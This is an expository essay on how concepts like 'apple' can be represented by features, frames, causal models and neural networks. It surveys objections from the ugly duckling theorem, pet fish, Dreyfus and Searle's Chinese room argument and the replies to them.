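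1(25 − 5 − 5) + 0.5(15 − 5 − 5) + 0.25(25 − 5 − 5) = 15 + 2.5 + 3.75 ≈ 21.

The brown apple shares no colour votes with the prototype, so its total is

1(0 − 30 − 30) + 2.5 + 3.75 ≈ −54.

The score depends on the weights as well as the votes. A red apple with bumpy skin would mismatch on texture as completely as the brown apple does on colour, but it would score 2.5 because texture has only a quarter of colour's weight.

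In their selective modification model, the adjective "red" acts on the colour attribute alone. It moves all the colour votes to red and raises the weight of colour, in this illustration from 1 to 2. The red apple's score against "red apple" is now

2(30 − 0 − 0) + 2.5 + 3.75 ≈ 66.

The adjective "brown" works in the same way, which gives these scores:

| | As an "apple" | As a "red apple" | As a "brown apple" |
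|---|---|---|---|
| the red apple | 21 | 66 | −114 |
| the brown apple | −54 | −114 | 66 |

The pattern fits people's ratings in earlier experiments. They rated a red apple as a better example of "red apple" than of "apple", and the corresponding difference for a brown apple was larger. In the model, the difference is 45 points for the red apple and 120 for the brown one. These ratings are hard to explain if "red apple" simply names the overlap between the set of red things and the set of apples, as in model-theoretic semantics, because everything in the overlap is equally an apple.

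The apple numbers are only illustrative, but Smith and colleagues also tested the model with data from people. Thirty students listed properties of fruits and another thirty listed properties of vegetables, with 90 seconds for each item. Each value received one vote for every time it was mentioned. Thirty more students then rated how well each item fitted descriptions such as "red fruit" and "long vegetable". The correlation between the model's predictions and the ratings averaged about 0.70 across ten concepts, and 0.88 for the four vegetable phrases.

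These results make the model look slightly better than it is, because Smith and colleagues set its four adjustable numbers to maximise the correlations. One of those numbers, the boost to the weight of the adjective's attribute, came out at about 4 for fruit and 8 for vegetables. The model also did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", which Smith and colleagues blamed on the choice of items, as few of the fruits were white or long. The students' favourites for "white fruit" were coconut, apple and pear, although the instructions had told them to judge the outside. A frame with separate colours for skin and flesh could at least represent their answer.

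Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, objected that an adjective changes more than its own attribute. People in their study judged small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" had apparently altered the expected size as well as the material. Smith and colleagues replied that people may simply remember the wooden spoons they have seen. They also granted that a brown apple is usually more shrivelled and less sweet than a red one, and suggested that such changes might be smaller than the change to the adjective's own attribute and come after it. A phrase that is new to everyone would be a better test. Most people would expect a glass hammer to break, though few can have learned this from seeing one.

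### Coffee and light bulbs

Barsalou's frames and the selective modification model both keep each feature the same wherever it occurs. Distributed representations don't have to. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky illustrated this in *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), with a cup of coffee. He took a pattern of small features for a cup with coffee in it and subtracted the pattern for an empty cup. A shortened version looks like this:

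| Feature | Cup with coffee | Empty cup | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| upright container | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| porcelain curved surface | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| finger-sized handle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 |

What remains represents coffee as found in a cup, hot, liquid and in contact with porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would leave a representation of dry grounds, and starting with a coffee tree would leave one of beans on a branch. Smolensky concluded that no single pattern for coffee appears unchanged in every context, and that there are many patterns with a family resemblance.

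The node COFFEE in a semantic network, by contrast, is exactly the same in every expression that contains it, so a program can easily move it from one expression to another. Smolensky's patterns allow this only approximately, but their features already fit the situation. A robot that has to carry the coffee needs to treat it as something that can spill if it is in a cup, and as something it can scoop if it is in a can.

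Yudkowsky's example of a "triangular light bulb" is harder because the two words conflict. Ordinary bulbs are rounded, so "triangular" has to replace that shape. But a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid, so anyone picturing the bulb has to choose something like a pyramid or a wedge. The glass and the glow can stay the same, and the screw base should stay round so that it can turn in the socket.

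The selective modification model would move all the votes for shape to "triangular" without specifying a pyramid or a wedge, or keeping the base unchanged. Minsky's separate agencies would have similar trouble if each changed its state without regard to the rest. To get a plausible bulb, a system needs constraints between features, like those in Barsalou's frames, and some way to revise one feature when it clashes with another. Yudkowsky's idea that concepts act on sensory images is attractive partly because "triangular" and "light bulb" would both have to shape the same image, so the clash would show up there and the system could work on it.

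### How far this competence goes

Competence with apples includes recognising one from a few clues, filling in its other properties, judging how typical it is and picturing one that nobody has seen. Yudkowsky (2002) grades how well a mental model fits the thing it models by what the fit allows a system to do. At the lowest grade, the model matches sensory input. At the next, it predicts future input. Above that, it helps the system choose between actions by their results. At the highest grade, it allows the system to start from a desired result and work back to the actions that would bring it about.

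A fruit-picking robot would reach the lowest grade if its features matched the apple in front of its camera, and the second if it correctly guessed what the far side was like. It would reach the third by choosing the riper of two apples, and the fourth by working out how to get one down from a high branch. Minsky's recogniser and the blegg networks reach the second grade at most. They predict unseen features, but something else has to decide what to do about them.

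More parallel connections won't necessarily supply the rest of what understanding requires. Yudkowsky remarks that enthusiasts compared early neural networks to the human brain, though the networks had at best the parallel architecture of an earthworm's brain. Minsky argued in 1990 for systems that combined numerical networks with symbolic programs, because purely numerical networks reasoned poorly and purely symbolic programs handled rough similarities poorly.

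Like the rule about seeds, these calculations don't depend on what the features refer to. The apples' scores would be the same if "red" and "brown" stood for two genres of book. In the experiment with fruit and vegetables, the votes were about fruit and vegetables because the students who wrote the lists knew those foods, not because of anything the model did.

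## Is a long list of features enough for a concept?

The students who listed properties had 90 seconds for each fruit. With more time, they could have added that an apple weighs less than a piano. Philosophers and psychologists have raised several objections to the idea that a longer list would bring a system closer to understanding apples, and some of these also apply to frames and other structured features.

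### The ugly duckling

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved that if every possible property counts equally, any two different things are as alike as any other two. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

Four objects are enough to show why: a red apple, a green apple, a pear and a red cricket ball. Any predicate, such as "is red", is true of some of the four and false of the rest. If two predicates are true of exactly the same objects, count them as one. Each object can then be in or out, which gives

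2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

possible predicates, from one that is true of nothing to one that is true of everything. Now count the predicates that the two apples share. Both apples have to be in, so only the pear and the ball can vary, and that leaves 2 × 2 = 4. The same reasoning works for every other pair:

| Pair | True of these two only | True of one more | True of a different one more | True of all four |
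|---|---|---|---|---|
| red apple, green apple | is an apple | is a fruit (pear) | is round (ball) | is smaller than a house |
| red apple, ball | is red | is round (green apple) | is not a green apple (pear) | is smaller than a house |
| pear, ball | is not an apple | is not a green apple (red apple) | is not a red apple (green apple) | is smaller than a house |

With n objects, each pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² predicates. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson measures the resemblance between two things by dividing the number of properties they share by the number that either has. The two apples share four predicates, and each has four that the other lacks, so their resemblance is 4/(4 + 4 + 4) = 1/3. The pear and the ball resemble each other to the same degree.

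Blumson explains why it doesn't help to exclude features like "is not a green apple", which may look like a cheat. The philosopher David Armstrong held that real properties can be joined by "and", but that there are no real properties of the form "not red" or "red or round". Suppose that red and round are both real properties. Some things are both, so red-and-round is a real property too. But being red is the same as being either red or red-and-round, since the second option adds nothing. That makes red an "or" property, which Armstrong doesn't allow unless the two options are the same property. So red must be the same property as red-and-round. The same argument applies to round, so red and round are the same property. An object could then have only one property, and any two different objects would have none in common, so all pairs would again be equally alike.

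Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and give them different weights, according to how natural or important they are. Suppose "apple", "fruit", "round" and "red" each weigh 1 and the other twelve predicates weigh nothing. The red apple now resembles the ball more than the pear. Raise the weight of "fruit" to 3, and the order reverses:

| Red apple compared with | All 16 weigh the same | Four weigh 1 | "Fruit" weighs 3 |
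|---|---|---|---|
| green apple | 1/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 |
| pear | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| cricket ball | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Differences in similarity therefore come entirely from the weights, and a theory of similarity has to explain how those weights are set. One proposal is to give simpler predicates more weight. *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (Imafuku, 2025) treats each predicate as a computer program that generates the set of things it is true of, and gives a program of length L the weight e^(−βL). If β is ln 2, each extra bit halves the weight, so a predicate that takes ten more bits counts about a thousandth as much. If β is 0, all predicates count equally and the ugly duckling theorem applies again.

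However, the length of a program depends on the language. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe grouped the ugly duckling theorem with "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is grue if it is green and people examine it before a certain date, or if it is blue and they don't. "Grue" needs this long definition in a language whose basic words are "green" and "blue", but "green" would need one if the basic words were "grue" and its opposite, "bleen".

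Animals and working programs never start with every possible predicate. An eye responds to some wavelengths and not others, and a hungry animal has more use for an apple's taste than for its distance from the moon. Training can teach a network which of its inputs help with a task. So similarity is still possible under the theorem, but it can't depend only on the number of features two things share.

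### Plums and lawnmowers

In 1985 the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin raised a similar problem about plums and lawnmowers. Both weigh less than 10,000 kg (and less than 10,001 kg), neither can hear well, and a person can drop either. Murphy and Medin argued that people ignore such features because they have theories, meaning ordinary beliefs about how things work. These theories pick out the features that matter and explain why those features go together.

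One of their examples is a guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. People may well conclude that the guest is drunk, but hardly anyone would list "jumps into pools with clothes on" as a feature of drunk people. People infer drunkenness from what they believe alcohol does to judgement. Theories can also make the same feature matter more for one object than another. Medin and Shoben found that people consider the curve more important for a boomerang than for a banana, though both are typically curved. You couldn't find this difference by counting how many bananas and boomerangs are curved.

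Defenders of features can reply by adding the explanations to the representation, for example as a causal model. This is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and a probability for each effect given its causes. Bob Rehder and other psychologists have proposed that people represent many categories this way, and judge whether an object belongs to a category by how likely the category's causes are to produce the object's features.

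Suppose half the apples in an orchard are ripe. A ripe apple has a 90% chance of being red and, independently, a 90% chance of being sweet. For an unripe apple both chances are 10%. If you see a red apple, there is a 90% chance that it is ripe, so the chance that it is sweet is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Now a child picks an apple at random and paints it red. Paint doesn't ripen fruit, so the chance that this apple is sweet is only

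0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50.

A system that stored only how often red apples are sweet would give 0.82 both times. The causal model gives the right answer for the painted apple because it has arrows from ripeness to colour and to taste, but none from colour to taste.

Causal models are a good answer to the complaint that lists leave out the links between features. They help less with choosing the features, since someone still has to decide to include ripeness and leave out distance from the moon. The example of the guest who jumps into the pool also shows how much knowledge an explanation can draw on. To explain the jump, a model would need to cover alcohol, parties, wet clothes and embarrassment, which together involve a good part of everyday life.

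### Which one is red?

The binding problem in Petersen's lolly example also arises when a plain list describes separate objects. A red ball next to a green box gives the list {red, round, green, square}, and so does a green ball next to a red box. Adding "shiny" and "wooden" makes the problem worse, because each of these features could also belong to either object.

Frames can give each object its own slots, but many neural networks have no slots. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this into a general argument against networks as models of the mind. They first observed that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", a property of thought they called systematicity. Del Pinal, in *Prototypes as Compositional Components of Concepts*, gives an example closer to the ball and the box: anyone who can work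 out the meanings of "purple apple" and "red ball" can also work out "red apple" and "purple ball".

Symbol systems explain systematicity easily, because they build the thought that John loves Mary and the thought that Mary loves John from the same parts by the same rule. A network that represents a thought only by which units are active doesn't guarantee systematicity. An engineer could build one with a state for the first thought and none for the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network without parts and rules can't explain systematicity, and that a network with them is a symbol system running on unusual hardware.

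Smolensky replied with a way for networks to combine patterns, called the tensor product. In a small version, each colour and each shape is a pair of numbers:

- red = (1, 1) and green = (1, −1)
- round = (1, 1) and square = (1, −1)

To bind a colour to a shape, multiply each number in the colour by each number in the shape, which gives a grid of four. To represent two objects at once, add their grids:

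```
 red ball       green box       whole scene
  1   1          1  -1            2   0
  1   1    +    -1   1     =      0   2

 green ball     red box         whole scene
  1   1          1  -1            2   0
 -1  -1    +     1  -1     =      0  -2
```

The two scenes now have different grids. The network can also recover the colour of the round object. It multiplies each row of the grid by the numbers for "round", adds the results and halves them. For the top scene this gives

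(2 × 1 + 0 × 1)/2 = 1 and (0 × 1 + 2 × 1)/2 = 1,

which is (1, 1), or red. For the bottom scene it gives (1, −1), or green. No single cell in the grid stands for red, so this is still a distributed representation. The procedure is the same for every colour and shape, so a network that can represent the top scene can represent the bottom one too.

The method has drawbacks. If colours and shapes each took 100 numbers, the grid would need 10,000 cells, and adding a location that also took 100 numbers would raise that to a million. The colours can be recovered separately only if the patterns for different shapes don't overlap, as here, where 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. And if both objects were round, looking up the colour of the round one would give a mixture of red and green. A better design would bind features to places or to individual objects.

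Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of a symbol structure are physically present whenever the structure is, whereas "red" is not physically present in the grid. They also argued that Smolensky had shown only that a network *can* be systematic, and hadn't explained why minds always are. This second objection seems to apply to symbol systems too, since a programmer can write one that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Tensor products or frames are still enough for a system that only has to avoid mixing up the colours of an apple and a pear.

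### Pet fish

The tensor product leaves "red" and "ball" unchanged when it combines them, but some concepts don't combine this way. Typical pets are cats and dogs, and typical fish are cod and trout. A goldfish is a poor example of a pet or a fish, but an excellent example of a pet fish. It also lives in a tank, which is typical of neither pets nor fish.

In *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996), Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore used this case against the theory that concepts are prototypes. They argued that concepts are productive, meaning that people can form and understand endlessly many new combinations of them. Concepts must therefore be compositional, which means that the meaning of a combination depends only on its parts and how they fit together. Prototypes aren't compositional, so they concluded that concepts can't be prototypes.

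The selective modification model handles "pet fish" poorly, because "pet" is not the value of a single attribute in the way that "red" is a colour. Frames with constraints do better. Suppose the frame for fish requires a fish to live in water, and the frame for pets requires a pet to live in its owner's home. A program that also stores the fact that homes are dry can infer that a pet fish needs a container of water, such as a tank, and should be small enough to fit in one, which rules out cod. But the fact that homes are dry comes from neither "pet" nor "fish", so Fodor and Lepore could say that the program is not combining the two concepts compositionally.

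Hampton (2017), in *Compositionality and Concepts*, accepts this and argues that people's concepts aren't strictly compositional either. He gave 36 people a list of 43 activities and asked which were sports and which were games. Four weeks later he asked the same people which were "sports that are also games" or "games that are also sports". Logically, these phrases should cover only the activities a person had put in both groups. But people accepted 54% of the activities they had earlier called sports but not games, and 25% of those they had called games but not sports. The opposite mistake, rejecting an activity they had put in both groups, was much rarer, at 11%.

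Hampton explains the result by supposing that people pool the features of the two concepts. Suppose sports and games have three features each, and an activity needs two of them to qualify. The combined concept then has six features, and an activity needs four. An activity with all three sport features and one game feature has four, so it counts as a sport that is a game, even though it has too few game features to count as a game.

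In another study, Hampton asked people how important features were to concepts such as "pet" and "bird" and to their combinations. Ratings for the individual concepts predicted ratings for the combination well, with a correlation of about 0.8. But there were exceptions, as with the goldfish's tank. Pet birds lost "cuddly" from pets and "fly south in winter" from birds, and gained "lives in cages" and "talks".

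People might have learned about cages from seeing pet birds, but that can't explain how they understand phrases they have never heard. Del Pinal describes an experiment by Johnson and Keil in which people listed features of an "arctic bicycle", such as spiked tyres, and of a "hospital bicycle", such as meters and dials. Most of the features ranked as typical of such new phrases were not typical of either word on its own. This suggests that people reason about what the thing would be for and where it would have to work, which is much the same ability Murphy and Medin had in mind.

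Del Pinal nevertheless thinks prototypes can be compositional. On his account, a prototype includes what things are for, where they come from and how they behave, as well as how they typically look. Context can affect which of this information a person retrieves for each word, but after that, general beliefs have no further effect on how the words combine. So if what someone knows about fish already includes that some live in tanks, "pet" could prompt them to retrieve that information. It is less clear that anyone's idea of a bicycle already includes dials.

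Fodor also raised objections about logic. The selective modification model gives "purple" extra weight in "purple apple", but any finite weight makes a green apple a very bad example of a purple apple, when it isn't one at all. A frame can handle this by treating purple as a condition the apple must meet instead of a default. "Not a cat" is harder because there is no typical thing that isn't a cat. That leaves almost nothing to put in the frame's slots, so the representation needs something like the logician's "not". Attribute-value models can therefore handle many combinations, provided they also have logic and access to general knowledge.

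### Chairs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992) that no list of features could capture even an ordinary chair. A description of its wood or metal doesn't tell anyone which objects are chairs, because an object's use makes it a chair. That use depends on human bodies, which get tired and bend in certain places. If our knees bent backwards like a flamingo's, chairs as we know them would be useless. A chair's use also depends on customs, since people in traditional Japan managed without such chairs.

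Minsky proposed storing several typical chairs as frames, along with the differences between them. Dreyfus replied that legs and backs come in so many forms that a program can only recognise them as parts of something it already takes to be a chair. Minsky also suggested falling back on a description of function, such as "something one can sit on", but that also fits saddles, thrones and toilets. For toy chairs, Minsky suggested taking account of contexts such as art and play, and Dreyfus asked which features a program would use to recognise play. Each answer seems to require another list of features. The philosopher Edmund Husserl tried to spell out what people expect of everyday objects, and after some twenty years called the work an "infinite task".

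Understanding chairs also includes knowing how to use them. People can get into and out of deck chairs, dentist's chairs and beanbags, and they sit differently at an interview than in a bar. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write all of this down.

Dreyfus made a similar point about chess. A program can add up the values of the pieces without understanding the game, but whether a position is overextended depends on the player's strategy. White's advanced pieces may be a weakness in one plan and part of an attack on the king in another. Two positions can be alike even when no piece stands on the same square in both. Dreyfus expected that some human experts would keep beating the best programs in every field where expertise comes from experience. He was wrong about chess. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of moves, and twenty years later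 AlphaZero learned to judge whole positions by playing against itself.

The best reply to Dreyfus is that a system can learn what nobody can write down, as AlphaZero illustrates. A network trained on photographs of chairs adjusts its connections until it labels them correctly, and no programmer has to define "leg" or "back". What one part of the picture contributes can depend on everything around it. Dreyfus took this alternative seriously. In an essay, he and his brother Stuart contrast programs that manipulate symbols with networks modelled on the brain, and quote David Rumelhart and Donald Norman's remark that information is better thought of as "evoked" than "found". *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* describes large numbers of young researchers turning to networks after the problem of common sense had gone unsolved for twenty years.

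Bodies and customs still matter when a network learns from data. The photographs show chairs that people built for their own bodies, and the labels come from people who sit in them. The network learns some of the results of these customs without taking part in them. That may be enough to recognise a chair in a photograph, or even to predict which one would hurt someone's back. A robot that had to sit in a chair and follow the customs of a job interview would need to learn much more.

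### What survives

The binding problem rules out plain lists but not frames or tensor products. Causal models supply many of the links between features that Murphy and Medin found missing from feature lists. The pet fish example is a problem for structured features too, but mainly for structures that have to work without general knowledge. Dreyfus's argument applies to any description that people have to write by hand, however well organised, but has less force against systems that learn.

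The ugly duckling theorem applies to frames, causal models and networks. Each gives some features more weight than others, and its structure alone can't justify that choice. In people, the choice depends on their senses, their needs and what they already believe. In a machine, it can come from a programmer or from training, and either source may be enough for competence with apples if the choice is good.

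## Does the Chinese room argument reach feature structures?

A system might handle apples competently without having any states that are about apples. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that running a computer program is never enough to produce such states. He imagined a program that answers questions as well as a person does, and concluded that running it would give a computer no understanding. On his view, the computer would lack intentionality, the philosophers' term for aboutness.

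### Hamburgers and squiggles

Searle directed his argument at the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. In another, he is very pleased with the hamburger and leaves a large tip. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no for the first story and yes for the second, although neither text contains the answer. Schank's programs could give the same answers because they stored a script, a description of what normally happens in a restaurant.

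A script is much like one of Minsky's frames, except that it covers a sequence of events. By default, a customer who orders food also eats it, but details in the story can override this. So Searle's first target was already a kind of feature structure, not just a set of suggestive names.

Some enthusiasts held that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle called this view strong AI, as opposed to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind. To test strong AI, he imagined doing the computer's work himself, locked in a room and knowing no Chinese. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching characters by shape and choosing which characters to hand back. He doesn't know that the first batch is a script, the second is a story and the third is a set of questions, or that the characters he hands back are the answers.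 In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.

The people outside also give Searle stories in English, and his answers to questions about those look as good to them as his Chinese answers. But he knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while all he knows about the Chinese symbols is that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He has everything the program could give a computer, and he still doesn't understand the Chinese stories. Searle concluded that a computer running the program wouldn't understand them either.

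The idea of a person standing in for a computer is older than the Chinese room argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1948 described a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know how to play chess.

The same trick works with graded features. Suppose the man in the room has this table:

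| | 红 | 圆 | 甜 | 脆 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 苹果 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 梨 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 板球 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Someone passes in a question in Chinese about whether an apple is more like a pear or a cricket ball. Following the rules, the man subtracts one row from another, squares the differences and adds them up. He gets 0.69 for the second row and 1.18 for the third, so he hands back 梨, which means "pear". The answer is correct, but he has no idea that the question was about fruit. If the table had four thousand columns instead of four, he would need more paper but still wouldn't know what the question was about.

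### Three premises

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, reduced the argument to three premises, which he called axioms:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not what semantics consists in, and is not enough to produce it.

It follows that running a program is not what having a mind consists in, and is not enough to produce one.

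Adding features doesn't affect the first premise, because a computer multiplies 0.7 by 2 in the same way whether the 0.7 measures redness or rainfall. Searle added that the same program could in principle run on very different hardware, such as old beer cans wired together and powered by windmills. This applies both to a program that compares feature vectors and to one that looks up IS-A(APPLE, FRUIT).

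The second premise is about people, so it doesn't depend on how a program represents apples. Searle mentions critics who reject it and hold that the brain has only syntax. But that would mean denying that anyone ever thinks about apples, which is a lot to give up to defend a program.

That leaves the third premise. Searle said that the Chinese room demonstrated it, but also that it was true by definition at one level. If "syntax" means form considered apart from any meaning, then syntax doesn't include meaning. But that leaves open whether a running machine, with all its features and the connections among them, has *only* syntax.

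Searle also imagined that the man gets bored and reads the Chinese characters as moves in a chess game, while a woman at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Searle saw no limit to the meanings people could assign this way. But a rich feature structure makes such readings harder to find. To read the fruit table as a table about chess, someone would need four properties of chess pieces that vary together the way colour, shape, sweetness and crispness do. With thousands of features, most alternative readings would fail to fit some of them. Some philosophers, including William Rapaport, think that enough relations among symbols can supply meaning, which would make the third premise false.

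Searle denied only that anything could think *just by* running the right program. He considered brains to be machines, and he left open whether people could build a thinking machine out of silicon.

### The man and the system

The most common objection to Searle's argument is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. He doesn't understand Chinese, but perhaps the whole system does.

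Searle answered this "systems reply" by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle also found it hard to believe that a person and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese if the person alone did not.

The philosopher Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, points out that the original argument invalidly moves from a fact about the man to a conclusion about the system. A company may have sold pyjamas to Korea, for example, even though its cleaner never has. Having the man memorise the rules repairs the argument only if we also assume that when a person can't do something, no part of that person can either. As a counterexample, Copeland imagines a man whose kidnappers install a program on a small area of his brain. That area can now prove theorems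 in a branch of logic, but the man can't prove them himself, or even follow the proofs when they appear on a screen.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1980) compared the man who memorises the program to Mr Hyde, and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, if the process meets certain other conditions.

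Suppose someone tells this man in Chinese that the apples on the table are poisoned. He applies the rules, replies in excellent Chinese that nobody should touch them, and then eats one. Searle could say nothing in the man understood the warning, while McCarthy could say the man's head contained two minds, but the one that understood the warning did not control his hand.

Searle replied that the only reason to believe in a second mind was that the answers were good, and whether good answers are enough was the question in dispute. He added that an observer could also describe a stomach as processing information, and nobody thinks stomachs understand anything. The comparison is weaker for a system with rich features, such as the causal model that treats a painted apple differently from a naturally red one, because it would be hard to find anything in a stomach that corresponds to apples, paint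 and ripeness in this way.

The systems reply therefore shows that the man's failure to understand doesn't imply that the system fails to understand, but it gives no reason to think the system does. Copeland himself thinks Schank's program did not understand.

### What is in the rule book?

Searle described the man in some detail but said hardly anything about the program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the story an "intuition pump", and argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that it discourages readers from imagining how complex the program would have to be. To hold any conversation in Chinese, the program would need layers of knowledge about the world, the conversation so far and what the other person was likely to say next. Readers who kept this in mind might be less sure that nothing in the system understood Chinese.

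Even in a modest network of 1,000 features, with a link between every two, the man would need nearly six days to complete one round of updates at one second per link. The network might need many rounds to settle.

Searle had already allowed his opponents "any formal program you like", and could reply that a million meaningless steps produce no more understanding than one. But that reply relies on our confidence that a process too large to picture contains no understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an older thought experiment in which Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing against one another, and nothing to explain a perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would have the same trouble, even though people with brains understand Chinese, so failing to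 find understanding among the parts does not show that it is absent.

Another objection is that the rule book may be the wrong kind. The online essay *Verbal parity* attributes this objection to the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. Two rule books could always lead to the same answers but work differently. The first lists every possible conversation, with a reply next to each. The second contains a model of the world, whose parts correspond to things such as apples, paint and ripeness, and affect one another as those things do. A man asked about the painted apple would look up the answer in the first book, but with the second he would work it out from the fact that paint doesn't ripen fruit.

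The essay combines this objection with the systems reply, arguing that the man understands nothing with either book but that a room with the right model could understand Chinese. Searle didn't make clear which kind of book he meant. Feature structures matter here because a set of features with causal links is one way to write the second book. On this view, two systems could give identical answers even though only one understands, so good conversation wouldn't prove understanding.

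But the essay also requires the model's inputs and outputs to have suitable causal connections with the things it models. Searle thought that adding cameras and arms would only give the man more symbols to handle. He had in mind a kind of content that doesn't depend on the surroundings, and held that a brain in a vat could have the same thoughts as a brain in a body, although most of its beliefs would be false.

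### A gym full of people

By 1990 many researchers hoped that neural networks would avoid the problem. Searle had considered a similar case in his first paper, a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, perhaps with many parts running in parallel. He replaced the neurons with water pipes and had the man open and close the valves. The right answers would come out, but he thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand them.

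In the 1990 article Searle replaced the pipes with people. His Chinese gym is a hall full of men who speak only English and do the work of the units and connections in a network. Copeland suggests how they might do it: players hand each other green tokens to excite and red tokens to inhibit, with more tokens for a stronger connection. Suppose a player switches on when he has at least two more green tokens than red. If one neighbour gives him three green tokens, another gives him one green and a third gives him two red, his total is

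3 + 1 − 2 = 2,

so he switches on and hands tokens to the next players on his list. He may be acting as the network's feature for ripeness, but he doesn't have to know that. Searle concluded that the gym could give correct answers in Chinese although nobody in it, and nothing about it as a whole, could learn what the words meant.

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote a companion article. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, replied that no single neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. They also worked out how big the gym would have to be. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 10³ connections each, so with one person for every connection it would take at least

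10¹¹ × 10³ = 10¹⁴ people,

or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If anyone did assemble such a system and copied the brain's pathways faithfully, the Churchlands thought that we should expect it to think.

Searle accepted that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lacked, but said that this would have nothing to do with computation, because one man with a rule book can compute anything the gym can and still not understand Chinese. Copeland objects that this conflicts with Searle's own warning that a simulation can lack the properties of the real thing, as when a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves no one wet. By the same reasoning, a man who simulates a network may fail to understand Chinese even if the network understands it.

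This defence works well for a network built as a physical device, whose units really excite and inhibit one another. It works less well for most feature structures in use, including most neural networks, because they are programs on ordinary computers, and a man who works through such a program by hand is *running* it, as the computer does.

### A man with a magnet

The Churchlands also attacked the third premise directly. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and they imagined an opponent who argued against him in Searle's style:

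| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Programs are formal | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Premise 2 | Minds have contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Premise 3 | Syntax alone is not enough for semantics | Forces alone are not enough for luminance |
| Conclusion | Programs alone are not enough for minds | Electricity and magnetism alone are not enough for light |

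To support the third premise, the opponent describes a man in a dark room who moves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this should produce electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark. The waves are there, but at one stroke per second, each would be about 300,000 km long, and its frequency would be about 10¹⁵ times too low for visible light. The third premise is therefore false, even though the dark room makes it seem obvious.

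The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They also expected traditional symbolic programs to fail, but for practical reasons, such as the programs' slowness at recognising objects. They denied that imagining a room could establish Searle's third premise. They thought the premise already carried "90 percent of the weight" of the conclusion, since the two claims are almost the same.

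Searle answered that the cases differ. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists can explain light in terms of them. Formal symbols have no power except to bring about the next step in the program. A computer might conceivably give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but then the hardware would be responsible, and strong AI treats the hardware as irrelevant.

This seems too quick. A key opens a lock because of its shape, whether it is brass or steel. A pattern of features in a running machine could likewise have effects because of its form, whatever the machine was made of. But Searle was right that the analogy with light is no evidence that programs produce meaning. Maxwell calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves, and it matched the measured speed of light. Nobody has a comparable calculation that starts from a program and shows what its states are about.

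### The level that carries the meaning

The philosopher David Chalmers thought that Searle's argument was stronger against some programs than others. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) distinguishes computational tokens, the smallest items that a program manipulates, from representations, which stand for something. In a semantic network, these are the same items, so the token APPLE that the program manipulates also stands for apples. In a network with distributed representations, the program works on units and connections, but only a pattern over many units stands for apples.

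Chalmers argues that the third premise is false if "syntactic" means following rules without regard to meaning. Brains are syntactic in that sense too, because whether a neuron fires depends only on physical properties of the signals it receives, yet people have thoughts about apples. He therefore suggests the weaker premise that syntax at one level is never enough for semantics *at the same level*. This version still applies to APPLE, but it doesn't apply to a distributed pattern, just as the physics of neurons doesn't prevent people from having thoughts.

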